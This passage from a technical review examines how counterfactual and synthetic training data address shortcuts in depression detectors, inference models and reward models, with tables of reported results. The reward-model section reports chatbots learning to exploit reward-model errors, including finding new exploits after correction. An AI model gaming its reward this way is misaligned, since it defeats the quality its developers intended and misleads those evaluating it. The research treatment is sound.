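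Developers should remove the interviewer's turns, which is easy to do. The answers still contain traces of the questions, though, since few people mention their therapist unless asked. Synthetic speech could help if depressed and healthy voices speak exactly the same sentences. Then no property of the words predicts the label in the synthetic set, including properties that nobody thought to measure. Judging by Li and colleagues' description, CDoA balances neither topics nor individual sentences.

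### The speaker's gender

A shortcut can also come from the voice itself, and then no choice of sentences will remove it. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley report that 39% of the women in the DAIC-WOZ training set are depressed, compared with 22% of the men. They discarded recordings until each combination of gender and diagnosis had 14 people. DepAudioNet's macro-F1 on the development set then fell from 0.627 to 0.539 with one training schedule and from 0.634 to 0.549 with another. They conclude that gender bias had inflated the earlier scores.

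That explains only part of the fall, at most. In the development set, 37% of women and 31% of men are depressed, so gender is of little use to a detector there. With only 35 people in the set, chance could account for much of the difference. Four versions of a network that works on the raw sound wave changed much less, by −0.031 to +0.022. Their F1 for depressed men, the rarest group in training, rose in every case, as it should with balancing, but the development set contains only five depressed men.

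The test set is better for studying this shortcut, because almost the same share of women (7 of 24) and men (7 of 23) are depressed. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, used it to test a method that changes the model and leaves the data alone. One network predicts depression from gender only, with output G, and another from gender and voice, with output F. The final score for each class is

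log σ(G + F) − log σ(G + F₀)

where σ converts a number to a probability and F₀ is the output that the second network would give with no information. The subtraction removes what the system would have concluded from gender alone. G is the same for all women and the same for all men, so at the moment of decision this amounts to a separate threshold for each gender. (Training the two networks together also affects what the second one learns.)

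Hu and colleagues applied the method to two detectors and report that overall F1 rose from 0.626 to 0.644 for one, called STA, and from 0.776 to 0.804 for the other, NetVLAD. Working back from their published scores gives the number of people in each group:

| | STA, before | STA, after | NetVLAD, before | NetVLAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women found, of 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Depressed men found, of 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
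| Healthy women wrongly flagged, of 17 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Healthy men wrongly flagged, of 16 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The STA detector found seven depressed people both before and after the correction. Afterward it found two more men and two fewer women, and its F1 improved only because it raised one fewer false alarm. Both detectors now flag men more often than women, although the true rates are nearly equal, so the correction seems to have gone slightly too far. Hu and colleagues say that the method restores the detection of "true pathological features". The method redistributed errors between men and women, which may well be fairer, but these counts are weak evidence that either detector got better at detecting depression.

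Another response is voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like a different speaker. *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained an emotion classifier briefly, so that it learned only the easiest patterns, and split the clips for each emotion by how well the classifier fitted them. It then converted each well-fitted clip to the voice of a speaker from a badly fitted clip with the same emotion. If a training set had 240 angry clips spoken by men and only 12 by women, the well-fitted angry clips would mostly be men's, and some would be converted to women's voices. The method needs no gender labels, and on CREMA-D it achieved the best balance of accuracy and fairness among the methods compared.

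Voice conversion could turn recordings of depressed women into recordings of depressed men. But it risks removing the signs of depression too, because these overlap with the characteristics that identify a speaker.

### Edits that are too narrow

The clearest examples of good counterfactuals that didn't help come from work on text, although early results were good. Kaushik and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 1,707 original film reviews. It correctly classified 79.3% of other original reviews but only 55.7% of the revised ones, in which crowd workers had reversed the verdict. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 81.5% and 92.0%.

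BERT, a pretrained language model, also did better on other kinds of text when half of its 3,400 training reviews were revised than when all were original. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

The same approach failed on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on 1,700 sentence pairs plus 6,600 edited versions. On text from new sources, this model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On a test that added an irrelevant negation to each sentence, it did worse than models trained on the ordinary pairs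 or on the 1,700 originals alone. The edited set was also more repetitive, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how accurate edits can do harm. In one example, a picture caption describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" so that the sentence contradicts the caption. The word "two" appears in both versions, with opposite labels, so the model learns that it doesn't matter. The model may then overlook the contradiction when another sentence says "three children". Every feature the editor leaves unchanged looks spurious, even if it is real evidence.

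In a simplified linear model, they prove that partial edits can be worse than no augmentation. They put the threshold at about 77%, meaning that augmentation hurts if the edited features carry less than that share of the real signal. (Working through their stated assumptions gives 50%, but the argument is the same.)

They tested this by training RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time, always with 1,400 examples:

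| Training examples | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on either kind of edit raised accuracy on tests of the same kind but lowered it on the other two tests in the table. The exception was training on pairs in which the editor had replaced whole phrases. Those models scored 77.1% on replaced words and 76.4% on inserted words, slightly above models trained on the ordinary pairs, probably because replacing a phrase covers many smaller edits. Using more kinds of edit with the same number of examples raised accuracy on text from new sources. Joshi and He also found that the crowd workers had often created contradictions by inserting a "not", which made negation an even better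 predictor of "contradiction". On sentences where that correlation doesn't hold, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

The amount of data and the strength of the model mattered too. Edited pairs beat ordinary ones only in training sets smaller than about 2,000 examples. With the full edited set, BERT scored about the same as with ordinary pairs, but RoBERTa's score fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to have a language model rewrite reviews more freely. Training on these rewrites beat training on Kaushik and colleagues' minimal edits in most tests on new kinds of text.

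Speech generators could easily cause the same problem. DepFlow's severity setting barely changes pitch, so a detector trained to tell the healthy version of a sentence from the severe one will learn to ignore pitch, as in the example of the word "two". Using several generators that alter different features would reduce this risk, as would keeping plenty of real recordings in training.

### Reward models and their many shortcuts

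Reward models are a more recent test of generated counterfactuals. They score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one. The preferred answers are often longer and better formatted, so the model may learn to reward length and formatting instead of quality.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome that adds two kinds of synthetic pair. To make the model sensitive to quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites an answer so that one attribute, such as its factual accuracy, gets better or worse. The better version is the correct choice. To make the model ignore everything else, they attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them as a tie. Neither answer is any good there, so a difference in score can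 only reflect things like length and style. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 for a difference of 2.

Rewriting an answer in a different style may accidentally change its content, a problem that affects most counterfactuals. The ties avoid it because they are made by swapping the question, which requires no rewriting. They also don't target a particular shortcut, so the developer doesn't need a list of shortcuts.

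On RewardBench, a standard test in which the model has to choose the better of two answers, Crome did better than ordinary training and than RRM, an earlier augmentation method. The table shows accuracy for versions built on Gemma-2-9B:

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
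| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's gains are large for safety and reasoning but less consistent elsewhere. On hard chat questions, it scored one to three points lower than RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and training objective.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from ignoring shortcuts. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test after altering the questions in ways that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. When a weaker model wrote the counterfactuals, Crome beat RRM by 3.2 points on the altered questions and 2.6 points on the originals, so most of its advantage was already present without the alterations. Still, adding ties of any kind worked better than using the quality pairs alone, so teaching the model what to ignore did help.

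The choice of ties also matters. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies ties between an answer and a copy with only its spurious features changed. In its analysis, a tie's effect on training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the scores the model currently gives the two versions. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally, while a difference of 1 gives 46% of the maximum effect and a difference of 4 gives 96%. Training on the ties with the largest differences reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as training on a larger number of randomly selected ties.

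A developer of a depression detector could generate many word swaps and train on those that change the detector's score most. But the score may change because the generator altered the voice along with the words, so the selected clips need especially careful checks.

A reward model that stops relying on one shortcut may still rely on others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Neither of these problems occurred without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replacing it with another.

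*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a similar failure with corrective data. The researchers retrained a reward model on pairs in which the worse answer used an exploit they had already found. A chatbot trained against the retrained model still learned to exploit it, mostly in different ways.

Reward models are tested more severely than depression detectors, because training a chatbot amounts to a long search for the reward model's errors, while patients don't look for ways to fool a detector. But a detector can also replace one shortcut with another during its own training, so a developer who has reduced a detector's reliance on sentiment should measure its reliance on topic and gender again.

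The table lists the conditions under which each of these failures is likely, how a developer could recognise it and what might help:

| Condition | Sign in the results | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The words are real evidence, and few patients mask where the detector will be used | Losses on congruent recordings outweigh gains on conflict recordings, once each counts in proportion to how often it occurs | Generate only enough conflict examples to match the expected masking rate, or report separate scores for voice and words |
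| Another cue also predicts the label | A model given only that cue, such as the interviewer's questions, does about as well as the detector, or error rates differ between men and women | Remove the interviewer's turns, use the same sentences for both classes, balance gender and report the number of errors in each group |
| The synthetic examples vary only a few features | Accuracy rises on the kind of edit used in training and falls on others, or the same amount of ordinary data works as well | Use several kinds of edit and more than one generator, and keep real recordings in the training set |
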